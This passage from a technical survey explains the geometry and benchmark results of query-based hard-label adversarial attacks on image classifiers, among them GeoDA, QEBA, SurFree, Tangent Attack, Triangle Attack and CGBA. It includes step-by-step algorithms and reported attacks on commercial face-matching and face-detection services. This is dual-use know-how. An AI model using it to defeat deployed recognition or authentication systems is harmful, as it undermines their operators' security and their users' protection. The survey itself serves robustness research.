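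In the four-pixel example used for RayS, the boundary is the surface 3δ₁ + 2δ₂ − 2δ₃ + δ₄ = 0.24, and the smallest perturbation that reaches it depends on the norm. The smallest l∞ perturbation changes each value by 0.03. The smallest l2 perturbation is (0.040, 0.027, −0.027, 0.013), with length 0.057. The smallest l1 perturbation raises the first value by 0.08 and leaves the others unchanged.

The attacker uses only the direction of v. As in qFool, they run a binary search from the source along this direction to find a new boundary point, then repeat the process from there.

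### How large the error of an estimate can be

Rahmati and colleagues bound the error of the estimate as follows. On a flat boundary, the average of signed standard Gaussian samples tends towards a vector that points along w and has length √(2/π), or about 0.80. With probability at least 1 − α, the average of N samples lies within

√(V/N) + √(2v·ln(1/α)/N)

of that vector. V is the variance of the signed samples added up over all directions, and v is their largest variance in any single direction. The central limit theorem would give a similar result only for very large N, while this bound holds for any number of queries.

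For standard samples, V is almost exactly the number of pixel values d, and v is 1. With 100 queries on a 224×224 colour image, the first term is 38.8, which is 49 times the length of the vector the attacker wants to estimate. The second is only 0.24 at 95% confidence, so nearly all the error comes from the number of directions. Reducing the first term to 0.80 would take about 236,000 queries and give an alignment of about 0.7.

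The bound is therefore too loose to guarantee anything at the query budgets these attacks use. GeoDA uses it mainly to show how the error depends on N, which determines how the attacker should divide the queries.

### Convergence on a curved boundary

With exact normal vectors, GeoDA converges to the shortest l2 perturbation if the boundary is not too sharply curved, meaning that its radius of curvature R is larger than the shortest distance r from the source to the boundary. The distance's excess over r then eventually shrinks by a constant factor λ in every round.

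Suppose the boundary in the flat-boundary example instead curves around the source with a radius of 10. The nearest boundary point is still at distance 1 from the source, and the current one is at distance 2. The first search along an exact normal vector reaches the boundary at distance 1.015, and the next reaches it at 1.0002.

In this geometry, λ is (r/R)², which is 0.01 in the example. Rahmati and colleagues give a smaller rate, r²(R − r)/(R²(R + r)), because one step of the proof takes the length of a triangle's side to be R + r when it is R − r. The proof still shows convergence with the corrected rate, but it also requires the current boundary point to be closer to the source than R. This is a much stronger condition than r < R, since the first boundary point may be hundreds of times farther away than the nearest one.

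### Dividing a fixed budget

In practice, the attacker has N queries to divide among T rounds. If round i receives Nᵢ queries and starts a search that ends at distance rᵢ, the bound on the final excess distance is

r_T − r ≤ λ^T(r₀ − r) + γ Σ λ^(T−i) rᵢ/√Nᵢ, summed over all rounds i,

where γ is a constant from the error bound. The first term is what remains of the initial excess, and only more rounds can reduce it. The sum collects the errors from imperfect estimates. An error made early shrinks by a factor of λ in every later round, so early estimates can be rougher than late ones.

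To find the best division, consider moving one query from one round to another. If this could reduce the sum, the division would not be the best one, so one extra query must be worth the same in every round. The benefit of an extra query in round i is proportional to λ^(−i)·rᵢ/Nᵢ^(3/2). Setting these benefits equal gives

Nᵢ ∝ (λ^(−i)·rᵢ)^(2/3).

Late in an attack, rᵢ hardly changes from round to round, so each batch should be about λ^(−2/3) times as large as the one before.

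Rahmati and colleagues use λ = 0.6, which makes each batch 1.41 times as large as the one before. They fix the first batch at 70 queries and choose the number of rounds to use up the query budget. With 5,000 queries, this gives ten rounds of about 70, 98, 138, 193, 272, 382, 537, 755, 1,062 and 1,492 queries. The last round receives 30% of the queries, and the last three receive two thirds. On a flat boundary, the alignment rises from 0.02 in the first round to 0.08 in the last. Ten equal batches of 500 would each give an alignment of 0.05.

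The large final batch matters because GeoDA, like qFool, ends far from the source when it searches along a poor estimate. With 20,000 queries, GeoDA takes 14 rounds and uses nearly 5,900 queries in the last one. HopSkipJumpAttack spreads the same budget over 42 rounds and never uses more than about 650 for one estimate.

The division is optimal only under several assumptions:

- The error from each round counts in full and in the worst direction.
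- λ is the same in every round.
- The distance rᵢ is constant. If it halved from one round to the next, the formula would give a ratio of 0.89 instead of 1.41, and the second batch should be smaller than the first.
- Binary searches cost nothing.

Rahmati and colleagues also tuned the value of λ by running the attack on ten images instead of measuring curvature. The rate in their convergence theorem can never exceed 0.09, and the corrected rate reaches 0.6 only if the radius of curvature is 1.3 times the distance to the boundary, which would make the boundary far from flat.

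Even so, it is sensible to increase the batch size from round to round. When the alignment is low, the search distance on a flat boundary is roughly proportional to 1/√N, as the formula assumes. With λ = 0.6 and constant distances, the bound's error term is 22% smaller for the growing batches than for ten equal ones. The growing batches also did better than equal ones in the tests. The worst result came from spending the whole budget in a single round, which cannot correct for curvature however many queries it uses.

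### GeoDA's l2 and l∞ results

Rahmati and colleagues tested the attack on the same 350 ImageNet photographs and ResNet-50 that they used to retest qFool. The table gives median perturbation sizes.

| Norm | Attack | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| l2 | HopSkipJumpAttack | 14.56 | 4.01 | 1.85 |
| l2 | GeoDA, all directions | 11.76 | 3.35 | 1.06 |
| l2 | GeoDA, low frequencies | 8.16 | 2.51 | 1.01 |
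| l∞ | HopSkipJumpAttack | 0.062 | 0.031 | 0.012 |
| l∞ | GeoDA, all directions | 0.053 | 0.022 | 0.009 |
| l∞ | GeoDA, low frequencies | 0.022 | 0.008 | 0.003 |

At 5,000 queries, GeoDA's median l2 perturbation was less than half the size of qFool's, even without the restriction to low frequencies. At 20,000 queries, it was only 5% smaller. Dividing the query budget carefully therefore seems to help most when the budget is small.

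GeoDA's lead over HopSkipJumpAttack is less certain. Chen and colleagues measured smaller medians for HopSkipJumpAttack in their own ResNet-50 test, at all three budgets, than GeoDA reached in its paper without the frequency restriction. The two tests used different photographs, so neither comparison is conclusive. GeoDA's budgets are also in some doubt, because an appendix to its paper gives the same three l2 medians for 500, 2,000 and 10,000 queries.

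### Changing as few pixel values as possible

GeoDA also has a sparse version, which tries to change as few pixel values as possible but can change each one a lot. The smallest l1 perturbation would change a single value, but one value can rarely change enough within its fixed range. The attacker therefore ranks the pixel values by |wᵢ| and moves the top k to their maximum or minimum, depending on the sign of wᵢ. A binary search finds the smallest k for which the image crosses the estimated flat boundary.

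This search needs no queries, since the attacker checks each candidate against their own estimate of the boundary. However, the final image may not be adversarial. To make success more likely, the attacker can aim for a surface slightly beyond the estimated boundary, but this means changing more values.

With 500 queries, the sparse version of GeoDA fooled the classifier on 88.44% of images and changed a median of 4.29% of the values. With 10,000 queries, the success rate rose to 91.17% and the median fell to 2.36%, or about 3,550 values. SparseFool, a white-box attack, succeeded on every image and changed only 0.23%. The extra queries made GeoDA's perturbations sparser but hardly raised its success rate, which suggests that the remaining failures come largely from treating the boundary as flat while making very large changes to individual pixels.

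### Biasing the samples

In GeoDA, the attacker can encode prior knowledge about the boundary's normal vector w in the covariance matrix Σ of the samples. On a flat boundary, the average of the signed samples then tends towards a multiple of Σw instead of w.

To use a second model, the attacker computes the normal vector g of that model's boundary and sets

Σ = βI + (1 − β)ggᵀ,

where I is the identity matrix and β is between 0 and 1. The samples have variance 1 along g and β in all other directions. A small β suits an attacker who trusts the second model, and β = 1 ignores it. Rahmati and colleagues took g from a white-box attack on ResNet-34, a smaller relative of the victim network, and report a marked improvement in the estimates. They also suggest using the estimates from earlier rounds in the same way.

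To use only low frequencies, the attacker sets the samples' variance to zero in every other direction. Σw is then the projection of the normal vector w onto the low-frequency subspace. More queries bring the estimate closer to this projection, which equals w only if w lies entirely within the subspace.

### QEBA's three subspaces

QEBA uses this restriction throughout. Li and colleagues present it as a targeted attack and take over HopSkipJumpAttack's binary search, sampling radius and step length. Each gradient estimate uses 100 queries. The attacker draws a random vector z with m components, where m is much smaller than d, and turns it into a perturbation of the image:

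u = Wz.

The columns of the matrix W are m perpendicular unit vectors in the space of images. If m equaled the full dimension d, the attack would be the same as HopSkipJumpAttack. Li and colleagues tested three ways of choosing W, each with m = 9,408, a sixteenth of d.

In QEBA-S, the spatial version, the attacker fills a 56×56 colour image with random values and enlarges it to 224×224 by bilinear interpolation, which blends neighbouring values. Like the blocks in RayS, this exploits the similarity of gradients at neighbouring pixels. Neighbouring pixels of the small image overlap once enlarged, so the directions they define are not exactly perpendicular, although the theory assumes they are.

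In QEBA-F, the attacker samples from the 56×56 lowest frequencies of the discrete cosine transform, a smaller set than qFool's 75×75.

In QEBA-I, the attacker learns the directions from other networks. Li and colleagues averaged the gradients of five ImageNet networks at each image and collected 280,000 of these averages. They applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a dataset varies most, and kept the top 9,408. The reference networks do not have to share the victim's design or training data. But the attacker needs access to other models and many images, which the spatial and frequency versions do not require.

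### The trade-off between dimension and lost signal

Li and colleagues define ρ as the length of the gradient's projection onto the subspace divided by the gradient's full length. Their theorem covers N mutually perpendicular samples and a margin whose gradient changes smoothly. As the sampling radius shrinks to zero, the expected alignment becomes

c·ρ·√(N/m),

where c depends slightly on m and is about 0.80 for large m. For larger radii, this is an upper bound, and a separate lower bound allows for curvature.

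Reducing m raises the alignment for a given ρ but usually lowers ρ. The next table applies the earlier alignment formula to 100 queries. The last column gives the smallest ρ at which sampling in the subspace does as well as sampling in all directions.

| Frequencies or pixels sampled | Dimension m | Alignment if ρ = 1 | ρ needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 224×224 | 150,528 | 0.02 | 1 |
| 56×56 | 9,408 | 0.08 | 0.25 |
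| 28×28 | 2,352 | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| 7×7 | 147 | 0.55 | 0.04 |

For the 56×56 subspace, the alignment can thus rise from 0.02 to at most 0.08. Li and colleagues observed ρ of up to 0.5 at this size, and a ρ of 0.5 halves the gain, giving an alignment of 0.04. The paper reports around 0.06, but its own formula does not support that. Because ρ measures length, a value of 0.5 means the subspace holds a quarter of the gradient's squared length. A random subspace of the same size would hold a sixteenth, giving ρ = 0.25 and no improvement.

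Sampling from a subspace gives a worse gradient estimate if ρ is below the break-even value, which can happen when a classifier relies on fine texture or when the attacker learned the subspace from unsuitable models. It can also do worse when the attacker has many queries, because the alignment cannot exceed ρ, whereas with sampling in all directions it approaches 1 as the number of samples grows. With ρ = 0.5 and the 56×56 subspace, sampling in all directions becomes better at about 59,000 queries per estimate, beyond any budget in these papers. With ρ = 0.3 this happens at about 7,100, not far above the size of GeoDA's last batch in a 20,000-query attack.

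In the flat-boundary example, if the subspace has ρ = 0.5, the best direction inside it makes an angle of 60° with the normal vector, and the line from the source along that direction meets the boundary at distance 2. The attacker started at distance 2, so adding perturbations from this subspace could not reduce the distance, even with a perfect estimate of the projection. An attacker who started at distance 388 could still get much closer.

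Under the l2 norm, restricting GeoDA to low frequencies helped less as the number of queries grew. It reduced the median perturbation by 31% at 1,000 queries, 25% at 5,000 and only 5% at 20,000. Under the l∞ norm the benefit lasted, and at 20,000 queries the low-frequency perturbation was still only a third as large as the unrestricted one. Part of the difference between two attacks in a published comparison can therefore come from the size of the subspace.

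### QEBA's success rates

Li and colleagues compared QEBA with HopSkipJumpAttack on a ResNet-18, using 50 pairs of correctly classified ImageNet photographs. One photograph in each pair was the source, and the other supplied the target class and the starting image. The larger MSE threshold in the table, 0.001, corresponds to an l2 size of 12.3, or a typical change of eight brightness steps. The smaller corresponds to an l2 size of 3.9, or about two and a half steps.

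| Queries | MSE threshold | HopSkipJumpAttack | QEBA-S | QEBA-F | QEBA-I |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.001 | 16% | 40% | 42% | 36% |
| 10,000 | 0.001 | 50% | 74% | 76% | 74% |
| 20,000 | 0.001 | 84% | 98% | 96% | 98% |
| 5,000 | 0.0001 | 2% | 8% | 6% | 4% |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 6% | 32% | 30% | 20% |
| 20,000 | 0.0001 | 28% | 70% | 66% | 68% |

All three versions did much better than HopSkipJumpAttack. At the smaller threshold, QEBA-S and QEBA-F succeeded slightly more often with 10,000 queries than HopSkipJumpAttack did with 20,000, so they needed about half as many queries. In theory, the saving should be larger if ρ = 0.5, because doubling the alignment would otherwise take four times as many samples.

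A single photograph changes each rate by two percentage points, so most differences between the three subspaces mean little. The learned subspace had no clear advantage over simple smoothing, even though building it took five networks and 280,000 gradients. Li and colleagues suspect that this is too few gradients to find the best directions in a space of 150,528 dimensions.

The attacks succeeded more often on a network that recognises 100 people in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. With 5,000 queries and the smaller threshold, QEBA-S and QEBA-F each succeeded on 96% of pairs and HopSkipJumpAttack on 76%. Li and colleagues attribute the higher rates to the smaller number of classes.

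### Tests on commercial face services

Li and colleagues also attacked two commercial services. The first, MEGVII's Face++, compares two photographs and returns its confidence that they show the same person. The researchers counted any confidence above 50% as a match and gave the attack only that decision. They considered this realistic because someone who logs in to an app with their face learns only whether the login worked.

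In one test, the attacker tried to alter a photograph of a woman so that Face++ would match it to a man. After more than 6,000 queries, HopSkipJumpAttack's image still showed a second pair of eyes left over from the man's photograph. QEBA's perturbations were smaller and smoother. In the other test, the attacker started from a picture of a cat and tried to stop Microsoft Azure's face detector from finding the woman's face. HopSkipJumpAttack left the outline of cat ears behind her head, and QEBA again produced smaller perturbations.

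Each test used only one pair of images, so neither gives a success rate. Li, Li and colleagues (2021) provided better evidence in *Nonlinear Projection Based Gradient Estimation for Query Efficient Blackbox Attacks*. They attacked Face++ with 40 pairs of faces and up to 2,500 queries, and all three versions of QEBA reached a smaller average perturbation than HopSkipJumpAttack.

### Learned projections and adjustable subspaces, 2021

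The 2021 paper's attack, NonLinear-BA, replaces the fixed matrix W with a neural network. The attacker first trains this network on gradients from five reference models to turn short random vectors into patterns that resemble gradients. On a CelebA network that detects whether a mouth is open, the best version reduced the mean squared error below 10⁻⁴ within a few hundred queries, while the other subspace attacks needed more than a thousand and HopSkipJumpAttack more than ten thousand. That version trained its network as a generative adversarial network, in which a generator learns to fool a second network. It stalled at larger perturbations when the gradients were more complex.

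In these tests, Li and colleagues measured low alignments on ImageNet, roughly 0.03 or less for every attack. The formula gives a somewhat higher value, 0.04, for 100 queries and ρ = 0.5. This difference may help explain why QEBA saves fewer queries than the theory predicts.

In *Progressive-Scale Boundary Blackbox Attack via Projective Gradient Estimation*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2021) studied how large the subspace should be. They proved bounds on the alignment that show the same trade-off between dimension and lost signal, and concluded that an intermediate size is best. To find that size, their attack, PSBA, starts with very coarse patterns and runs 1,000 queries on each of ten validation images. It repeats this at finer scales as long as the average perturbation keeps shrinking. *BlackboxBench*, a 2023 benchmark of black-box attacks, groups PSBA with QEBA as improvements to HopSkipJumpAttack's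 gradient estimate.

On all four image collections that Zhang and colleagues tested, the best scale was 28×28, which has a quarter as many dimensions as QEBA used. On Face++ it was 56×56. PSBA also trains a generative network on gradients from reference models, so its results do not isolate the effect of scale. With 2,000 queries on a ResNet-18 for MNIST digits enlarged to 224×224 pixels, PSBA succeeded on 78% of 50 pairs, compared with 60% for QEBA-S, 4% for QEBA-I, which uses a learned subspace, and 2% for HopSkipJumpAttack. On ImageNet, PSBA and QEBA-S both succeeded on 54%.

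## SurFree and the search for boundary points in a plane, 2020 to 2022

GeoDA and QEBA estimate the normal vector more efficiently per query. SurFree, which Maho and colleagues released in November 2020, uses no queries to estimate it. The attacker draws a random direction, which together with the line from the source to the current boundary point defines a plane. The attacker then searches that plane for the boundary point closest to the source. Tangent Attack and Triangle Attack, both from 2021, also choose each new point in a plane through the source and the current adversarial image.

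### The case against estimating the normal vector

The adversarial image does not improve while an attacker estimates the normal vector, so a plot of perturbation size against queries shows long plateaus, each followed by a drop. Maho and colleagues point out that earlier papers hid these plateaus by plotting progress against the number of rounds. When the query budget is small, the plateaus take up most of it. HopSkipJumpAttack, for example, completes only two or three rounds in 500 queries.

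Maho and colleagues also argue that the batch size hardly affects how fast HopSkipJumpAttack converges, as Simon-Gabriel and colleagues later found on small images. They therefore reduce the batch to zero and use the saved queries to try more directions.

The last step of that argument does not quite follow, because small batches could do as well as large ones and still do better than none. But the gap in the argument is smaller than it looks, because SurFree's attacker draws a random direction and tests which of its two signs leads to the adversarial side, which is close to estimating the normal vector from a single sample.

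The idea comes from earlier research on digital watermarks. A digital watermark is an invisible mark in an image, and a detector outputs only whether the mark is present. Someone who wants to remove the mark with the least damage to the image, and who can see only the detector's output, faces the same problem as a hard-label attacker. According to Maho and colleagues, watermarking researchers were already using binary search, gradient estimates at the boundary and smaller subspaces in work that began in 1997, and an attack from 2006 closely resembles HopSkipJumpAttack. The last watermarking paper they cite, from 2007, replaced gradient estimates with random directions, and SurFree borrows from it.

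### A circle through the source and the boundary point

Let x be the source, b the current boundary point and d the distance between them. Let u be the unit vector from x towards b, and v a random unit vector perpendicular to u. SurFree searches the circle that has the segment from x to b as its diameter. The point on it at angle θ from the current direction is

z(θ) = x + d cos θ (cos θ · u + sin θ · v).

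At θ = 0 this point is b, and at θ = ±90° it is the source. Turning by θ shortens the perturbation from d to d cos θ, so a 30° turn shortens it by 13%.

If the boundary is flat, it cuts the plane in a straight line through b. Thales' theorem shows that the circle meets this line at the point nearest the source:

1. Let p be the point on the line nearest to x. The segment from x to p is perpendicular to the line.
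2. If p differs from b, the triangle x, p, b therefore has a right angle at p.
3. By Thales' theorem and its converse, the points that form a right angle with the two ends of a diameter are exactly the other points of the circle. So p lies on the circle.
4. A line meets a circle in at most two points, which here are b and p. The circle's second crossing is therefore the nearest boundary point in the plane.

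The line also divides the circle into two arcs. The source lies on one, and the other, from b to p, is adversarial. An attacker who moves from b along the adversarial arc gets wrong labels as far as p and correct labels after it, so a binary search can find p. On the other side of b, every point has the correct label, so the attacker has to try both signs of θ. If the line is perpendicular to u, it touches the circle only at b, and no adversarial point in the plane is closer to the source.

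Suppose the plane in the flat-boundary example contains the true normal vector. The circle through the source and (1, √3) has its centre at (0.5, 0.87) and a radius of 1. It crosses the boundary again at (1, 0), which is the boundary point closest to the source, so the attacker can find this point without estimating the normal vector.

Maho and colleagues derive the circle differently. They look for the best angle θ at which to test an image that is a fraction α closer to the source. The candidate is adversarial for the widest range of possible boundaries when cos θ = 1 − α, and all candidates that satisfy this equation lie on the circle.

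The circle has another advantage, which holds even when the boundary is not flat. No point on it is farther from the source than b, so a search along it cannot increase the distance to the source, whereas qFool, GeoDA and HopSkipJumpAttack can after a poor estimate.

### One iteration of SurFree

An untargeted attack starts from a noisy version of the source, uses a binary search to find the first boundary point, and then iterates from there.

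1. Draw a random direction. The attacker divides the image into 8×8 blocks, as the JPEG format does, and applies the DCT to each. They keep the lower half of the frequencies and give each remaining weight a random value of −1, 0 or 1. They multiply it by tanh(|X|), where X is the source's own weight at that frequency, and transform the result back to pixels.
2. Remove the parts of this direction that point along u or along any of the last 100 directions tried. Rescale the rest to length 1 and call it v.
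3. Test the circle at 30°, −30°, 20°, −20°, 10° and −10°, and stop at the first adversarial image. If all six tests fail, discard the direction, reduce the largest angle by 2% and return to step 1.
4. After a success, use up to ten steps of binary search between the successful angle and the next larger one. The result becomes the new boundary point, and the largest angle grows by about 2%.

Starting with the largest angle makes sense because, on a flat boundary, if a turn succeeds, every smaller turn in the same direction would too. An increase in step 4 cancels a decrease in step 3, so the largest angle should settle where about half of the directions succeed.

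The attacker avoids recent directions because, when the boundary is flat, searching the same plane again after one complete search brings no further improvement. Going once through a full set of perpendicular directions would lead exactly to the nearest point on such a boundary. If the boundary is curved but smooth and convex, the attacker has to go through the set several times, and the search converges to a local minimum. Maho and colleagues also tried correcting for curvature by finding a third boundary point at half the angle and fitting a parabola. On MNIST, the gain did not justify the queries used by the two extra binary searches.

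Multiplying by tanh(|X|) reduces changes at frequencies that the source hardly contains, where they would be easier to see. Using a block transform matters more. After 1,000 queries on ImageNet, the mean l2 perturbation was 17.2 when the attacker drew directions from all pixels, 15.4 with half the frequencies of a DCT over the whole image, and 10.7 with half the frequencies of the block DCT. Keeping only a quarter of the whole-image frequencies increased the perturbation to 21.2, probably because that subspace left out too much of the normal vector.

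### How much one random direction gains

A random plane almost never contains much of the normal vector. In the flat-boundary example, the normal vector has a component of cos 60° = ½ along the current direction u. Let c be its component along the random direction v. A point au + bv in the plane lies on the boundary if a/2 + bc = 1, and the shortest such vector has length

1/√(¼ + c²).

In the 9,408-dimensional subspace that QEBA uses, c is typically about 0.009, even if the subspace contains the whole normal vector. Even a perfect search of the plane then reduces the distance by only 0.016%, from 2 to 1.9997.

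After k perpendicular directions, the distance is 1/√(¼ + c₁² + … + cₖ²). The squares of all the components c add up to ¾, so the distance eventually reaches 1. Reducing the distance by 1% from 2 takes about 63 directions, or roughly 400 to 600 queries at six to ten queries per direction. In the full space of 150,528 dimensions, it would take sixteen times as many queries, which is no better than the 6,000 or so draws that the Boundary Attack needs, so SurFree depends heavily on a good subspace when it is close to the source.

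Each direction shortens the perturbation much more when the boundary point is farther from the original image. At distance 20, a typical direction in the 9,408-dimensional subspace allows a turn of nearly 12° and shortens the perturbation by 2%. The attack therefore suits small query budgets, when the image is still far from the best solution.

### Results at small budgets

Maho and colleagues tested the attacks on a ResNet-18, using 350 correctly classified ImageNet photographs and the same starting image for every attack. The table shows the share of photographs for which the l2 perturbation fell to 10 or less and to 5 or less. Those sizes correspond to typical changes of 6.6 and 3.3 brightness steps out of 255.

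| Attack | Size 10, 500 queries | Size 10, 1,000 queries | Size 10, 2,000 queries | Size 5, 500 queries | Size 5, 1,000 queries | Size 5, 2,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJumpAttack | 13% | 23% | 40% | 7% | 9% | 13% |
| GeoDA | 25% | 52% | 70% | 14% | 21% | 39% |
| QEBA | 32% | 46% | 69% | 17% | 30% | 47% |
| SurFree | 44% | 57% | 73% | 23% | 31% | 50% |

SurFree did best in every column. At 500 queries and size 10, it was 12 percentage points ahead of QEBA, but most of its other leads over the runner-up were small. At 1,000 queries and size 5, it led QEBA by about four photographs. QEBA overtook it at around 3,750 queries. After 10,000 queries, the mean perturbations were 2.09 for QEBA, 2.72 for SurFree, 3.48 for HopSkipJumpAttack with small batches and 4.63 for GeoDA.

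Mahmood and Rathbun credit SurFree with creating adversarial examples in 500 queries or fewer. It does so for about 90% of the photographs if a perturbation of 30 is acceptable, but a perturbation of that size typically changes a pixel by 20 brightness steps.

The comparison does not isolate the effect of skipping gradient estimates, because SurFree also used a more effective block transform. GeoDA and QEBA drew their samples from a whole-image DCT, and HopSkipJumpAttack drew them from all pixels. When SurFree also used the whole-image DCT, it stayed ahead only up to about 800 queries. Nobody tested the other attacks with the block version. The MNIST result is better evidence for the argument, because SurFree searched all pixels there and still led up to about 5,000 queries.

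Reza and colleagues rejected the argument in 2023, when CGBA combined SurFree's circle with an estimated normal vector and reached smaller perturbations.

### Tangent Attack: a better step from the same estimate

Ma, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Finding Optimal Tangent Points for Reducing Distortions of Hard-label Attacks*, kept HopSkipJumpAttack's estimate of the normal vector but changed the next step. HopSkipJumpAttack steps straight along the estimate and then searches back to the source, but another point at the same distance from the current boundary point can give a better line to search.

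To find it, Ma and colleagues consider a hemisphere of radius R around the boundary point, on the adversarial side, and assume that everything inside it is adversarial. Each line from the source through the hemisphere crosses the flat boundary. The line that crosses nearest the source turns farthest towards the normal vector and is tangent to the hemisphere. In three or more dimensions there are infinitely many tangent lines, but Ma and colleagues prove that the best one lies in the plane of the source, the boundary point and the normal vector. A formula gives its tangent point without any queries. The attacker then uses one query to check that this point is adversarial, and if it is not, halves R and tries again.

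In the flat-boundary example with an exact normal vector, a hemisphere of radius 1 around (1, √3) has its tangent point at (1.5, 0.87). The line from the source to this point crosses the boundary at a distance of 1.155 from the source. A HopSkipJumpAttack step of the same length leads to (2, √3), and the search back toward the source reaches the boundary at a distance of 1.323.

The complete algorithms differ less. Both begin with a step length equal to the distance to the source, here 2. HopSkipJumpAttack can use the full step, but in Tangent Attack the attacker halves it because the tangent point would otherwise coincide with the source. Both attacks finish the first round at a distance of 1.155 from the source. In the second round, Tangent Attack reaches 1.013 and HopSkipJumpAttack reaches 1.049.

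The advantage fades in later rounds because the steps become shorter. When the estimate is nearly perpendicular to the current direction, as inaccurate estimates usually are, a tangent step turns the line by arcsin(R/d) and an ordinary step by arctan(R/d). In the second round, with the full radius, the turns are 45° and 35°. By round 25 they are 11.5° and 11.3°.

Ma and colleagues tested Tangent Attack on 1,000 ImageNet photographs and four networks. The largest gains came in targeted attacks. On Inception-v3, Tangent Attack reduced the mean l2 perturbation to 80.3 after 1,000 queries and 25.6 after 10,000, compared with 95.3 and 30.4 for HopSkipJumpAttack. In untargeted attacks on the same network, its advantage fell from 8% after 1,000 queries to 2% after 10,000, and on ResNet-101 it did slightly worse than HopSkipJumpAttack after 10,000 queries. This is consistent with the geometry, since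 an untargeted attack is much closer to convergence after 10,000 queries than a targeted one.

Ma and colleagues' explanation is that the boundary around a target class is smoother. This conflicts with the strongly curved boundaries that Reza and colleagues later plotted for targeted attacks.

For curved boundaries, Ma and colleagues replaced the hemisphere with half an ellipsoid with a narrower base, which places the tangent point higher above the boundary. On ImageNet, the mean perturbations of the two versions differed by less than 3%. The tangent step can also replace the ordinary step in other attacks built on HopSkipJumpAttack. Using it in QEBA reduced the mean targeted perturbation after 10,000 queries by 1% to 6%, depending on the network.

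### Triangle Attack: candidates away from the boundary

*Triangle Attack* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) returned to random planes. It avoids the queries that SurFree spends on binary search to stay close to the boundary, because it only requires the current image to be adversarial.

The source, the current adversarial image and the next candidate form a triangle. Let δ be the current distance from the source, β the angle at the source and α the angle at the candidate. The law of sines states that the sides of a triangle are proportional to the sines of the opposite angles, so the candidate's distance from the source is

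δ′ = δ · sin(α + β)/sin α.

The candidate's distance from the original image is smaller than δ if β + 2α is greater than 180°. The attacker can therefore choose the two angles and know, before sending a query, how much closer the candidate will be.

When α is 90°, the formula becomes δ cos β and the candidate lies on SurFree's circle. A larger α gives a shallower arc inside the circle, closer to the source, and a smaller α gives an arc outside it. With δ = 2 and β = 30°, the candidate is 1.73 from the source when α is 90°. At the limits that Wang and colleagues set for α, 84.3° and 95.7°, the distances are 1.83 and 1.63. Triangle Attack is therefore similar to SurFree, but the attacker can adjust the arc.

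For each plane, the attacker draws a random line through the source in the lowest 10% of frequencies, then tests a small turn, usually 11.25°, on both sides. If both fail, the attacker abandons the plane after two queries, where SurFree would use six. If one succeeds, the attacker runs a two-step binary search for a larger β. The attacker increases α by 0.57° after each success and reduces it by a twentieth of that after each failure. The reduction is smaller because failures are much more common.

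Wang and colleagues compared the attacks on 200 ImageNet photographs with 1,000 queries each. On ResNet-101, Triangle Attack reduced the root mean squared error to 0.01, an l2 norm of about 3.9, for 40.0% of photographs. SurFree came second with 27.0%. On ResNet-18, Triangle Attack's success rate was 51.5% with low frequencies only, 25.5% with all frequencies and 3.0% when it worked directly on pixels. Adding a binary search for the boundary to each round lowered the success rate, which supports the decision to leave it out.

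In the same test, Triangle Attack never reached a success rate of 60% on ResNet-18 at this threshold with up to 10,000 queries. The fixed minimum turn probably explains much of this. At α = 90°, a plane is useful only if the nearest boundary point in it is at least 11.25° away from the current direction. In the 9,408-dimensional version of the flat-boundary example, a typical plane just meets this condition at distance 20. At distance 2, the typical angle is only 1°, so the attacker rejects almost every plane. Lowering α to its limit only halves the required angle, whereas SurFree's largest angle can keep shrinking. In Reza and colleagues' later test on ResNet-50, Triangle Attack had the smaller median perturbation after 1,000 queries, 6.26 compared with 8.44 for SurFree. After 20,000 queries, Triangle Attack was still at 4.73, while SurFree had reached 0.97.

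Meng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Corrections and the Leveraging of Reinforcement Learning to Enhance Triangle Attack*, object to the rule for adjusting α, which assumes that a candidate farther from the source is more likely to be adversarial. This holds if the line from the source crosses the boundary once, but a line can enter a narrow adversarial region and leave it again. If the candidate lies beyond the region, reducing α moves it farther away, and the attacker can run out of queries without finding an adversarial image.

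Meng and colleagues' version learns from earlier queries when to raise or lower α. With 500 queries, it succeeded on 32.1% of 1,000 ImageNet photographs against ResNet-101 at the strictest threshold. The original succeeded on 37.6% with 1,000 queries. Meng and colleagues present this as nearly the same performance with half the queries, but they did not run the original with 500, so it is unclear how much the learning contributes. In their retest, the original's success also depended on the network. Against ViT-L, a large vision transformer, it succeeded on only 17.1% of photographs.

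Wang and colleagues suggest using Triangle Attack to get close to the source image quickly, then switching to an attack that estimates the normal vector. They tested this on ResNet-18, adding QEBA's gradient estimates after the first 2,000 queries. The combination succeeded on 95% of photographs within 7,000 queries at the strict threshold, while the best existing attack reached 92% with 9,000. Random planes covered most of the distance with few queries, and the gradient estimates became worth the queries they used once the image was close to the source.

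## CGBA: a semicircular search guided by the estimated normal, 2023

SurFree searches a circle through the source and the current boundary point, in a plane that contains a random direction. CGBA (Curvature-aware Geometric Black-box Attack) also searches a circle through the same two points, but replaces the random direction with an estimate of the normal vector. Reza and colleagues presented it in 2023 at ICCV, a computer-vision conference. One of them, Ali Rahmati, had led the work on GeoDA three years earlier.

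In qFool and GeoDA, the attacker searches from the source along the estimated normal vector, so any error in the estimate directly affects the result. In CGBA, the estimate only determines the plane of the search, and the classifier's labels determine how far to turn within it.

### One round of CGBA

An untargeted attack finds its first boundary point along a random direction, as in qFool. Let d be the distance from the source x to the current boundary point, and let u be the unit vector from x toward that point. Round t has four steps.

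1. Draw 30√t small Gaussian samples around the boundary point, query each one, and add them up with their signs. The sum, rescaled to length 1, is the estimated normal vector η.
2. Remove the part of η that points along u and rescale the rest to length 1. Call the result v.
3. Test the points z(ψ) = x + d cos ψ (cos ψ · u + sin ψ · v) at ψ = 45°, 67.5°, 78.75° and so on, halving the remaining angle to 90° each time. Stop at the first point that is not adversarial.
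4. Bisect the angle between 0° and that point. Stop when the adversarial and non-adversarial ends are within 0.0001 of each other, and take the adversarial end as the next boundary point.

Step 3 uses SurFree's formula. Reza and colleagues instead write each direction as a weighted sum of η and u, which gives the same points.

The bisection starts again from 0° even if the point at 45° was adversarial. Starting from the last adversarial point would usually save a query or two.

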